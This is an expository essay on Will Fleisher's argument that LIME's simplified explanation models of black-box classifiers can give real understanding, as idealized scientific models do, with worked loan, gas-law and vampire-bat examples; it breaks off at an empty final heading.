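# Will Fleisher's "Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI"

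## Explaining a black box with a simpler model, and the charge of rationalization

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, defends methods that explain an opaque machine learning model by building a simpler model of it. The simpler model works differently and sometimes gives different answers, but Fleisher argues that it can still help people understand the original, much as an idealized model in physics or biology gives understanding although parts of it are false. Fleisher first presented the paper at the Episteme conference in Negril, Jamaica, in August 2021, and *Episteme* published it online on 3 November 2022 as part of a special issue for that conference.

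### Black boxes and what to do about them

A black box model is one whose decisions people cannot follow. Fleisher's main example is the deep neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress in image recognition and translation. It consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by weights, adds the results, and passes on a signal if the sum is above a threshold. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand, and the procedure adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake on its training examples. A large network can have hundreds of billions of weights.

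Fleisher takes three reasons why people may be unable to understand a model from Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). First, the owner may treat the model as a trade secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be quite readable if the company released it. Second, people may lack expertise, since even a simple statistical formula means little to someone who has never worked with one. Third, a model may be too complex for even its developers to understand, a problem that publishing the code would not solve. The developers know how every unit works, how the units connect and which procedure set the weights, but they cannot say what a given unit or layer contributes to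 telling a cat from a dog.

When a model is opaque, developers struggle to find its faults, and rejected loan applicants have little information to help them contest the decision or improve their chances next time.

One remedy is to replace black boxes with inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or a linear formula with a few terms. Rudin's favorite example is a three-rule model that the CORELS learning algorithm found for the same task as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the two models have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate,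 at least when the data come as a table of meaningful features, and says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

Fleisher agrees that we have strong reason to use a simple model when it performs as well as a black box. But he thinks simple models do seem to be less accurate at image recognition, translation and game playing. Post hoc explanation is meant for those cases. It keeps the black box model and explains its outputs afterwards, usually with a simpler model that approximates it, called an explanation model. Some methods try to approximate the black box over its whole range of use. Others, called local methods, approximate it only for inputs similar to the one behind a particular decision.

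### How LIME works

Fleisher's test case is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a local method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Fleisher's paper mistakenly expands the L as "Linear". Ribeiro and colleagues chose to work with linear models, but their framework also allows other types, such as decision trees. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs no access to the inside of the black box model, only the ability to feed it inputs and record its outputs.

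Suppose a neural network has labeled a photograph "cat" and someone wants to know why. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches grayed out. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability that the network assigns to "cat". LIME then fits a linear model to the results, counting copies more the closer they are to the original. The model is a sum with one weight per patch, and only a few patches may have a nonzero weight. These weights are the explanation, which the user sees as the photograph with only the important patches left visible or, for something like a loan application, as a bar chart of the features that counted for and against.

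In symbols, let $f$ be the black box model, $x$ the input whose output needs explaining, and $G$ the class of simple models on offer. LIME picks the model $g$ in $G$ for which this total is smallest:

$$\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)$$

The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In the linear version it is zero if $g$ uses no more than a set number of features and infinite if it uses more. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$:

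$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the simplified description of that copy (for a photograph, the list of patches still visible), and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness, which shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$. So LIME picks the model short enough for a person to read that makes the smallest errors close to the decision being explained.

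An explanation model's faithfulness is how often it gives the same output as the black box model. An explanation model can be highly faithful locally, matching the black box on nearly all inputs similar to the one being explained, but match it poorly elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues regard local faithfulness as the minimum for a meaningful explanation, and they note that LIME can estimate it from its own samples and show the user the result.

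A simple model can match a black box's outputs without picking out the features the black box uses, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested separately whether LIME finds the right features. They trained two kinds of readable classifier on product reviews, limiting each classifier to ten words per review. Because the classifiers were readable, the researchers knew which words each one used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features in simple classifiers like these. Nobody can run the same check on a deep network, because there is no list of the features it "really" uses to compare with.

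### A refused loan

In an invented example, a lender's model approves an application if income minus debt is at least 30, or if savings are at least 50, with all figures in thousands. One applicant has an income of 45, debt of 20 and savings of 5. Income minus debt is 25 and savings are far below 50, so the model rejects the application.

We then generate samples by changing each figure by up to 10, so income runs from 35 to 55, debt from 10 to 30, and savings from 0 to 15. Some of these imaginary applicants get a loan because their income minus debt reaches 30, but none gets one through savings, because none has more than 15. If the samples are spread evenly over these ranges and all count equally, the best-fitting linear model raises its approval score by about 0.042 for each extra thousand of income, lowers it by the same amount for each extra thousand of debt, and gives savings a weight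 of zero.

The applicant would read this as "your income was too low and your debt too high, and your savings made no difference". With a cutoff score of 0.5, the linear model predicts approval once income minus debt reaches about 30.2, close to the true threshold of 30, and the two models agree on more than 99% of the samples. But they can disagree outside the sampled range. If the same applicant had savings of 60, the lender's model would approve the application, while the linear model would still predict a refusal.

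Savings gets a weight of zero in the example because the black box model does not use it inside the small range above. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that the standard version of LIME for tables gives zero weight, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model does not use. But the example is simpler than the software, which by default splits each feature into four bins, draws samples from the whole range of the lender's data, and weights each sample by how many of its features fall outside the applicant's bins. With these settings, a sample that differs from the applicant in every feature still counts about half as much as one that differs in none ($e^{-2/3}$, or 0.51). If the lender's records included people with savings above 50, the default program would normally report low savings as a point against the applicant. Whether LIME gives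 savings any weight therefore depends on how large a neighborhood its user chooses. The example uses a small one because Fleisher describes LIME as working with small changes.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known demonstration of LIME comes from the original paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, using 20 images they had picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

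They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to graduate students who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had driven each prediction.

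| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues say they trained the bad classifier intentionally, to find out whether people would detect the problem, although Fleisher retells the case as one in which the classifier had picked up a coincidental correlation in its training data. Because the researchers had planted the flaw, they knew the right answer and could tell that LIME had pointed to it. But for the same reason, the study doesn't show how often LIME exposes a fault that nobody planted. The same students also answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group that took a second look without the explanations, so some of the improvement may not be due to the explanations. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole increase from 12 to 25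 to a second look.

### The rationalization objection

Rudin's case against explanation models starts from the claim that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation model that was perfectly faithful to the black box model could replace it. If an explanation model agrees with the black box model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and someone looking at a particular explanation can't know whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the black box model. This inference is a little hasty for a method like LIME, which can at least estimate how well its model fits near the decision being explained.

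Rudin thinks it matters more that two models can give almost the same outputs while using different features, so even near-perfect agreement does not show that the explanation is right about how the black box model works. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data that Rudin has worked with, so a second model that predicts from race could match it fairly well and yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would be false of the original model. Rudin believes that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race and accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than "explanations".

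The example works best against explanation models fitted to data in which the features are correlated. The standard version of LIME for tabular data varies each feature independently, which breaks the correlations. Garreau and von Luxburg's result implies that this version would give race a weight of about zero if the black box model did not use race. Rudin's general point still holds, because LIME's linear sum is not the calculation that a neural network performs, however closely their outputs agree.

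Fleisher's objection takes its name from the wording of *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, which Babic, Gerke and colleagues published in *Science* in July 2021. They write that post hoc methods supply rationales that are "not necessarily the actual reasons" behind a prediction, nor causally related to them. They call the benefit "fool's gold" because people come away with a false impression of understanding the model better, which they term "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a quite different explanation, and that after a medical error the explanations may confuse an investigation instead of helping it.

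Rudin wants to replace black boxes with interpretable models. But Babic and colleagues would accept a black box where accuracy matters most, as in detecting heart arrhythmias, provided that regulators test it properly in clinical trials and stop asking for explanations. They reserve interpretable models for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, where patients have a claim to know the rules in advance. Their argument is mainly about health care, and they allow that approximations may help researchers come up with hypotheses to test.

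Babic and Cohen, two of the four authors, repeated the charge in a 2023 article that a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, found convincing. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to critics who call the explanations mere rationalizations. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that under certain conditions such explanations can give some understanding of the black box model as an object of study, but not an understanding of why it behaves as it does.

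Fleisher turns the complaint into an argument with three premises:

- P1: An explanation model computes a different function from the black box model.
- P2: An explanation model is imperfectly faithful to the black box model.
- P3: If an explanation model has both of these faults, it probably gives no significant understanding of the black box model.
- Conclusion: Post hoc explanations give no significant understanding of black box models.

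Fleisher grants P1. An explanation model is meant to differ in function from the neural network, because a copy would be just as hard to follow. In LIME's linear model, each feature contributes separately to the output, which is mostly not true of accurate deep networks.

Fleisher grants P2 for Rudin's reason, which is that nobody would need the black box if a readable model reproduced it perfectly. This shows only that an explanation model must differ from the black box somewhere in the full range of inputs. The explanation model can still be perfect within a small neighborhood, as Fleisher's account of local faithfulness allows. In the loan example, the rule "approve if income minus debt is at least 30" matches the lender's model on every sample, but the lender still could not use it for applicants with large savings. P2 holds if it concerns the full range, and Fleisher does not try to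 escape the objection by restricting P2 to the neighborhood.

Babic and colleagues hold that the understanding these methods provide is fake. Fleisher's version of the objection claims only that they provide too little understanding for the purposes people use them for. This weaker claim makes sense because understanding why something is so, which is roughly grasping an explanation of it, comes in degrees. Fleisher chooses it to make the objection stronger, since its premises are easier to defend and its conclusion would still be damaging. A method that gave real but negligible understanding would be no use to the refused applicant or to a developer looking for faults.

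The argument then depends on P3. Because P3 includes the word "probably", Fleisher cannot refute it with a single case in which an unfaithful model happened to teach somebody something. He has to show that a model with both faults can be expected to give significant understanding when things go well, so he turns to the sciences, where such models are common.

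## What understanding is, and how false models can provide it

Whether a model with both faults can give significant understanding depends on what understanding is. Fleisher offers a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to understand. He takes most of it from the philosopher of science Angela Potochnik and some from the philosophers Alison Hills and Catherine Elgin. On this account, a person understands why something is so if they grasp an explanation of it. An explanation consists of information about causal patterns that bear on why the thing is so. A person grasps the explanation if they accept it and can use and manipulate that information.

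### Causal patterns and grasping

A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another. It may hold only within limits, and it may have exceptions. To decide what counts as a cause, Fleisher uses a test from the philosopher James Woodward, who models all causation on controlled experiments. Someone intervenes on a variable X by changing it in such a way that any effect on another variable Y has to come through X. If interventions on X change Y in a regular way across a range of circumstances, X is a cause of Y. Heating a sealed, rigid container raises the pressure inside, so temperature is a cause of pressure. Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not bring rain, so the reading does not cause the weather, however well it predicts it. (Fleisher writes that an intervention leaves alone any variables lying between X and Y. This can't be quite right, because most causes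 work through intermediate steps. Woodward's requirement is that the intervention must not reach Y by some other route.)

Anyone who can run a black box model can do this kind of experiment on it. In the loan example, that means raising the income figure on the application, leaving the other figures alone, and running the lender's model again.

"Grasping" is a metaphor, and philosophers usually explain it as a set of abilities. For Hills, these include following an explanation, offering one, and explaining similar cases. Elgin and Potochnik emphasize knowing how to use the information. Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), describes someone without these abilities, who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about how. This person knows why the planet is warming but does not understand why, because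 they could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted.

The refused loan applicant had an income minus debt of 25,000, and the lender's model required 30,000. An applicant who can only repeat "my income was too low and my debt too high" understands little. One who sees that paying off some of the debt would help understands more, and one who can work out that repaying 5,000 would be enough understands even more. A person can have some understanding without having the highest degree of it. Fleisher points out that students who learn Newton's mechanics understand something about why objects fall, even though the theory is strictly false and a physicist who works on relativity understands more.

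A person can also accept an explanation without believing every part of it. A physicist can reason from a law that treats molecules as having no size while knowing that they do have a size. But on this account, as Potochnik makes explicit in *Idealization and Many Aims* (2020), the causal pattern an explanation describes must be present in the phenomenon, and it must be the one the person wants to know about. If LIME's linear model describes a pattern that the neural network doesn't have, the applicant who learns it gains no understanding of the decision, even if the explanation feels illuminating.

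### Interpretable, transparent and explainable

Fleisher uses understanding to define three words that researchers use inconsistently. Some people call a system transparent whenever it is not opaque, others only when its code is public, and Rudin uses the word for inherently interpretable models. "Interpretable" usually describes models that look simple enough to follow, with no agreed test. "Explainable" sometimes means the same as "interpretable", but more often it refers to post hoc methods. Fleisher proposes these definitions:

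- A model is interpretable for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree.
- A model is transparent to a stakeholder under exactly the same condition.
- A model is explainable to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with a post hoc method whose output puts the stakeholder in a position to understand why the system made its decision.

A stakeholder is anyone who develops, deploys or is affected by the system, so publishing the formula behind COMPAS might make it transparent to a statistician but leave it opaque to a defendant. Two researchers who disagree about whether a large decision tree is interpretable may have different users in mind, and the definitions clear up such disputes. Under them, secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity are all obstacles to understanding. But the definitions do not settle how much understanding is sufficient or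 whether any post hoc method provides it, so Rudin could accept all three and still deny that LIME makes a deep network explainable.

Fleisher distinguishes this sort of explanation from the moral justification that a lender may owe an applicant. But he thinks the two are connected, because a justification has to give the real reason for the decision in terms the applicant can understand.

The scheme has a gap between its sufficient condition, which concerns understanding why a decision came out as it did, and its definitions of "interpretable" and "transparent", which concern understanding a model. Fleisher acknowledges that philosophers disagree about which kind of understanding is more basic, but says his argument doesn't depend on the answer.

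### Páez on truth and whole models

Páez also wants researchers to aim at understanding, but doubts that they can explain black boxes at all. On the traditional view, an explanation has to be true, since otherwise Ptolemy's astronomy would explain the motions of the planets. Páez holds that nobody can give a true explanation of a deep network's decision, because nobody can trace the decision to particular causal paths through its hidden layers. Understanding is less demanding. A subway map misplaces stations and tunnels, yet it helps people understand the subway system as long as the lines and connections are right. Páez therefore recommends simple models that approximate the black box, and calls the understanding they give "non-factive", meaning that it can rest partly on falsehoods.

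Páez is less impressed by local methods. To understand one decision, he argues, a person must be able to say what would have happened with a different input, and that takes some understanding of the model as a whole. LIME lets people change inputs and watch outputs, which in his view gives them only a "functional" understanding and a weak basis for generalizing. This is hard to reconcile with his claim earlier in the same paper that adjusting a lever and observing the effects is an obvious source of causal knowledge. Woodward's test also calls for changing inputs and observing outputs. But Páez is right that experiments near one input are weak evidence about inputs further away.

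Páez's disagreement with Fleisher over explanation is partly about how to use the word. Páez reserves it for accounts that are strictly true. Fleisher follows Potochnik in treating explanations as acts of communication that convey information about causal patterns to a particular audience, so a simplified account can count as an explanation.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez compares simple models of an entire black box with scientists' toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealized. One example is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a complex model for classifying patients' risk of diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the original model, but people in a user study answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

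Scientists sometimes simplify because they cannot yet solve the full problem, and they expect to put the details back later. Páez points out that this makes no sense for the tree, which would become the black box again if someone restored them all. He also does not think that such a tree isolates the factors that matter, because an algorithm can produce many different simple models that perform equally well. He concludes that the value of these models lies in what people can do with them.

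Fleisher's case is narrower, because LIME's model has to match the black box only near one input, where users can test the match. The argument from many equally good models is also a little weaker than it looks, even for approximations of the whole model. The passage Páez quotes to support it is about simple models fitted to data, whereas a model of a black box can be checked against the black box itself. Still, several small trees could approximate the black box equally well.

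### The ideal gas law

Fleisher's first scientific example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, where $P$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of gas in moles, $T$ the absolute temperature and $R$ a constant. Fleisher calls this Boyle's law, which is actually the special case where the temperature and the amount of gas stay fixed, so that pressure is inversely proportional to volume.

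Physicists can derive the ideal gas law by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Neither assumption is true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation, which is itself idealized but more accurate, corrects for both:

$$P = \frac{nRT}{V - nb} - \frac{an^2}{V^2}$$

The constant $b$ allows for the size of the molecules and $a$ for their attraction. For carbon dioxide, $b$ is about 0.0427 liters per mole and $a$ about 3.64 bar·liter² per mole². One mole at 300 K then has these pressures:

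| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 liters | 1.014 bar | 1.010 bar | 0.4% |
| 2.5 liters | 9.98 bar | 9.57 bar | 4% |
| 0.5 liters | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

The ideal gas law thus has both faults that critics find in explanation models. Its predictions are wrong outside a certain range, and it misrepresents how molecules behave. But it also captures a causal pattern that holds approximately for most gases, and physicists know roughly where it breaks down. Learning the law enables someone to work out what heating a sealed container will do.

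### Vampire bats

Fleisher takes a more extreme case from Potochnik. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has found no blood can get some from another bat, which regurgitates part of its meal. It is puzzling that natural selection would favor giving food away. Fleisher credits the biologist Gerald Wilkinson, who studied this behavior in 1984, with showing that a repeated prisoner's dilemma helps explain how it could evolve.

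In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bat loses 1 point by giving blood and gains 4 by receiving it. In a single exchange, a bat does best by taking blood and giving none. But over ten exchanges, two bats that always share earn 30 points each. Now suppose some bats play tit for tat, sharing at first and then copying their partner's last move, while the rest are cheats that never share. A cheat paired with a tit-for-tat player earns 4 points in the first exchange and nothing afterwards. If bats pair up at random, tit-for-tat players earn more on average than cheats once they make up about 4% of the population.

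Biologists who use models like this assume that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually, so each strategy spreads strictly according to how much it helps bats survive and reproduce. They also assume that bats interact only in pairs. In a real colony, a few sharers could die out by chance even if sharing is beneficial (an effect called genetic drift), and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Biologists leave these influences out because they matter enough to obscure what the benefit of reciprocity contributes.

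### What idealizations may distort

Philosophers largely agree that models like these give understanding, but they disagree about which falsehoods are acceptable. Michael Strevens holds that idealizations distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. On his view, setting the forces between gas molecules to zero is a vivid way of showing that they do not matter. His account fits the gas at 24.6 liters very well. At 0.5 liters, however, the forces lower the pressure by a fifth, so it would be a mistake to present them as irrelevant.

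Unlike Strevens, Potochnik thinks scientists may distort even a real difference-maker if it is incidental to the pattern they want to understand. She would let the ideal gas law explain a pressure that differs somewhat from its prediction because of intermolecular forces, as at 2.5 liters. Strevens could reply that the forces make no difference to the pressure to within 5%, so the two views may be close here. They differ more clearly about the bats, where drift may really have affected how common sharing became. Potochnik accepts the assumption of an infinite population as long as drift has not swamped selection and the aim is to understand selection's role, though the assumption would be useless to someone studying drift.

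Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, defends falsehoods that are "true enough" for the purpose at hand. She agrees with Strevens that some inaccuracies are harmless, but adds that scientists often ought to leave details out, because too much information hides patterns. One of her examples, taken from Potochnik, is a model of water dripping from a tap. It treats the water as a vertical line and ignores gravity near the moment a drop breaks off. Elgin argues that even someone who could calculate every detail of every drop might never notice that different liquids have the same shape at that moment.

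Potochnik presents her view as more permissive than Elgin's about setting aside real difference-makers, but they differ little here, since Elgin also accepts models that use infinite populations to set aside drift, which she says is always present. They differ more over why people need idealizations. Potochnik attributes the need partly to the limits of human minds. Elgin thinks this undervalues models, which she compares to calculus, because calculus extends what people can work out and nobody regards it as a crutch.

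### Do the false parts deserve any credit?

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, accept that idealized models can give understanding but argue that nobody has shown that the falsehoods in them have any value for understanding beyond convenience. Their main example is again the ideal gas law. Physicists can derive a more accurate equation without assuming that molecules do not interact. For one mole it reads:

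$$\frac{PV}{RT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \cdots$$

The term with $B$ accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with $C$ for interactions among three, and so on. With the van der Waals constants above, $B$ for carbon dioxide at 300 K is about −0.103 liters, so the pair term lowers the pressure by 0.4% at 24.6 liters and by 21% at 0.5 liters. A physicist can see from this that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas, without assuming there are none.

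The false assumption that gas molecules don't interact lets physicists reach the same conclusion with less work and notice it more easily. But Sullivan and Khalifa argue that it does so only because it is nearly true of thin gases. Where interactions do matter, the assumption would lead physicists to wrongly treat them as irrelevant.

Sullivan and Khalifa reject the natural reply that anything that makes people more likely to reach the truth has value for understanding. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ has nothing to do with gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. The fantasy leads these people to a truth, but crediting it with epistemic value seems absurd. Sullivan and Khalifa suggest that philosophers have confused being able to read a model easily with understanding the phenomenon it represents. In work with Doyle, Egan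 and colleagues, Khalifa himself once counted easier calculation and salience as valuable for understanding, but he later rejected that assumption.

Sullivan and Khalifa apply the same reasoning to models that isolate a single cause. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two types of people live on a grid and move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbors are of their own type. The grid ends up segregated, although nobody wants complete segregation. Schelling left out moving costs, racist laws and much else. Sullivan and Khalifa argue that we can learn about real cities from his model only because later models based on survey data found the same influence at work. The same argument applies to the bat model. It shows that reciprocity could make sharing beneficial, but only observations of bats can show that this is why they share.

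Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), replies that idealizations help because they are false. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law and game theory when more accurate models are available, and she thinks this is hard to explain if only truth is valuable. For example, the constants $a$ and $b$ in the van der Waals equation differ from gas to gas, so the equation shows their shared pattern less clearly than the ideal gas law does. But she grants that philosophers can maintain the truth-centered view, and Sullivan and Khalifa have a good answer to this example. The correction terms in their more accurate equation shrink toward zero for every gas as it gets thinner, which also reveals the shared pattern. Their approach may work less well elsewhere, because it requires separating a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, and *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of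 the best scientific models can't be separated like this.

Fleisher's reply to the rationalization objection needs only the claim that idealized models can give significant understanding, and this claim holds up. Sullivan and Khalifa accept it, and they concede that without the idealization scientists would probably have been less likely to notice that the interactions are irrelevant. Fleisher's further claim, that the misrepresentations themselves promote understanding, is harder to defend. He can keep it if he means only that they make understanding easier to reach. But if he means that the falsehoods deserve credit for the understanding, he needs to answer Sullivan and Khalifa, who hold that a falsehood helps only where it leads to the same conclusion as a more accurate account. Physicists have such an account of gases, but nobody has a human-readable one of a deep network, so anyone who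 wants to know whether LIME's simplifications are safe has to experiment on the network itself.

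## The argument that LIME produces idealized models

Fleisher argues against P3 by claiming that LIME's models work like idealized models in science. A LIME model carries information about causal patterns in the black box model. For the cat photograph, the pattern might be that hiding the ears lowers the probability of "cat". The linear model is false of the network, but Fleisher classes its falsehoods as idealizations. He distinguishes these from distortions, which are misrepresentations that mislead or do not help understanding. Since idealized models in science can give significant understanding, he concludes that LIME's models can too.

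This argument needs a way to tell an idealization from a distortion. Fleisher lists three benefits of idealization in science: it makes a model simple enough to understand, flags things that make no difference, and focuses attention on one causal pattern. He treats each benefit as a sign that a misrepresentation is an idealization. These signs are defeasible (further evidence can overturn them), and they count only for a model that already fits the observations and predicts well. LIME's linear model would have to match the black box near the decision and correctly predict its output for new inputs there.

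### Simplification

Simplifying sometimes only saves effort, as when an engineer uses the ideal gas law instead of a more accurate equation. In other cases, people could not understand the phenomenon without simplifying it. Fleisher gives the example of an economic model that includes everything that affects recessions, which would be too complicated to teach anyone anything. A deep network is too complicated in the same way, and LIME replaces it with a sum that a person could work out with pen and paper.

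LIME clearly has this benefit, but that is weak evidence that it produces idealized models. Fleisher grants that anyone can write a simple model that is obviously false. In the loan example, a rule that refuses everybody is simpler than LIME's linear model and matches the lender's model on 72% of the samples, but an applicant could learn nothing from it about what to change.

### Flagging

The ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. Physicists know that the real forces are not zero, so they can read the zero as a sign that the forces make no important difference. Fleisher thinks LIME's gray patches work in the same way. They represent most of the photograph as contributing nothing to the network's calculation. This is false, because the calculation includes the whole photograph, but the gray shows which patches make no important difference. If only the snow remains visible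 in a photograph of a wolf, a developer can see that the classification depends little on the animal.

A flag works only for people who know that the value is false. A developer may know this about a gray patch, but a refused applicant who sees no bar for savings has no reason to think that the lender's model ever uses savings, and would take the missing bar literally. People without technical training are the least likely to recognize a flag, yet Fleisher says in a 2022 conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, that the right idealization depends on the audience and that LIME's idealizations help these people.

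LIME's limit on the number of features, $K$, can also give relevant features a weight of zero. In the version Ribeiro and colleagues describe, LIME selects $K$ features and then calculates their weights, so every other feature gets zero. Income and debt matter equally in the loan example, but with $K = 1$ LIME would have to drop one of them. If it dropped debt, the applicant might conclude that debt made no difference, although repaying 5,000 would have secured the loan. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained the outputs of Inception, Google's image classifier, they set $K$ to 10 and showed only the patches that counted in favor of a label. The gray area could therefore also hide patches that counted against the label.

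Other zeros depend on what LIME puts in place of a feature when it switches the feature off. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) discusses this problem. Deleting a word from a text is straightforward, but a lender's model may accept only applications with a valid salary. LIME then has to compare the applicant's salary with another salary, and it is unclear which. In photographs, graying out a patch that is already gray changes nothing, so if a network recognized elephants by their gray skin, LIME could give the skin no weight. Blurring the patches instead would make it look as if the network used only fine texture and ignored color.

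Fleisher himself raises another difference from physics. The constants $a$ and $b$ in the van der Waals equation can take a continuous range of values that ends at zero. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law, which is therefore a special case of the more accurate equation. Nobody can derive LIME's linear model from a neural network in this way. Fleisher replies that Strevens, whose account of flagging he uses, does not require a continuous range or a derivation. He adds that Strevens gives examples of flagging that have neither, including some from simulations of many interacting individuals.

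This is a good answer to the question of whether LIME's zeros can be flags at all. But the derivation also lets a physicist calculate the error at any volume by putting the real values of $a$ and $b$ back into the equation. Someone using LIME can find the error only by running the black box model.

### Focus on one causal pattern

Fleisher compares LIME's focus to that of the bat model, which leaves out genetic drift and sexual reproduction to highlight the benefit of sharing. A deep network contains a huge number of causal patterns, many of them involving single units or features that match no human concept. The refused applicant wants to know which factors led to the decision and how to get a different one next time, and doesn't need those patterns.

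LIME finds these patterns by using only inputs similar to the applicant's. Fleisher defends this on practical grounds, because people are more likely to make small changes. An applicant gains more from learning that a slightly higher income would be enough than from learning about an enormous change to their existing loans.

However, LIME measures the size of a change by the numbers in the data, which can be a poor guide to how hard the change is to make. Someone who forgot to list an account can easily go from 5,000 to 50,000 in savings, but nobody can change their age by even a year. The comparison with the bats is also imperfect because the biologists decided what to leave out and stated it as an assumption, whereas a LIME user chooses a neighborhood without knowing which features will drop out of the explanation.

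### Two readings of the same zero

In the loan example, LIME gives savings a weight of zero, even though savings of 50,000 would reverse the decision. The weight is zero because LIME focuses on small changes, and savings make no difference within the range it sampled. An applicant who took the zero as a flag that savings make no difference at all could miss the easiest way to get the loan.

The zero that debt could receive with $K = 1$ has a different cause again. The applicant sees the same thing in each of these cases:

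| Why the weight is zero | Effect of a small change | Effect of a large change |
|---|---|---|
| The black box model never uses the feature | None | None |
| The feature matters only outside the sampled range (savings) | None | Can reverse the decision |
| LIME reached its limit on features (debt, if $K = 1$) | Can reverse the decision | Can reverse the decision |

Fleisher could reply that flagging and focus are compatible if the explanation includes the range. For example, "Savings of up to 15,000 would have made no difference" is true, and the applicant could safely rely on it. But the bar chart Fleisher describes shows only how important each feature was.

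The conflict comes from combining two accounts of idealization. Flagging fits Strevens's account, and focus fits Potochnik's, which is more permissive. Different features of the same model can serve these two purposes, and scientists can usually learn which purpose each feature serves from the paper that presents the model, but the applicant has only the chart.

### What the argument does to P3

P3 is a claim about what is probable, so Fleisher has to do more than show that some explanation models give understanding. He argues that idealizations make understanding more likely. But if they raised the share of successful explanations from 5% to 20%, any given explanation would still probably fail. Fleisher also concedes that successful uses may be relatively rare at present, partly because different methods often disagree about which features mattered most. If successes are rare, P3 is true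 of current methods.

The three signs follow from LIME's design, so they do not help to settle how often LIME succeeds. Misleading and good LIME models alike are short, leave out features whenever there are more than the limit allows, and concentrate on one neighborhood. The signs are a reason to think that LIME can produce idealizations, but only a model's success in matching and predicting the black box can show that LIME has done so in a particular case.

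Yet if P3 is only a claim about how often explanations succeed, it is not much use to the critics. Since every explanation model has both faults according to P1 and P2, P3 would then amount to the claim that most explanation models give no significant understanding, which is roughly what the critics wanted to prove. For the faults to matter to the argument, P3 has to mean that having them is enough to make understanding unlikely.

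The ideal gas law and the bat model are good evidence against this stronger claim, since both have the two faults and scientists still learn from them. A critic could answer that these models are the successes, and that scientists have discarded many other simplified models that taught them nothing. That is fair, so the comparison with science cannot show that a new, untested explanation model will probably succeed. But Fleisher's main conclusion still holds. Neither fault rules out significant understanding in principle, so critics of LIME need evidence about how well it performs, not just the fact that its model differs from the black box.

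### The opposite lesson from the same comparison

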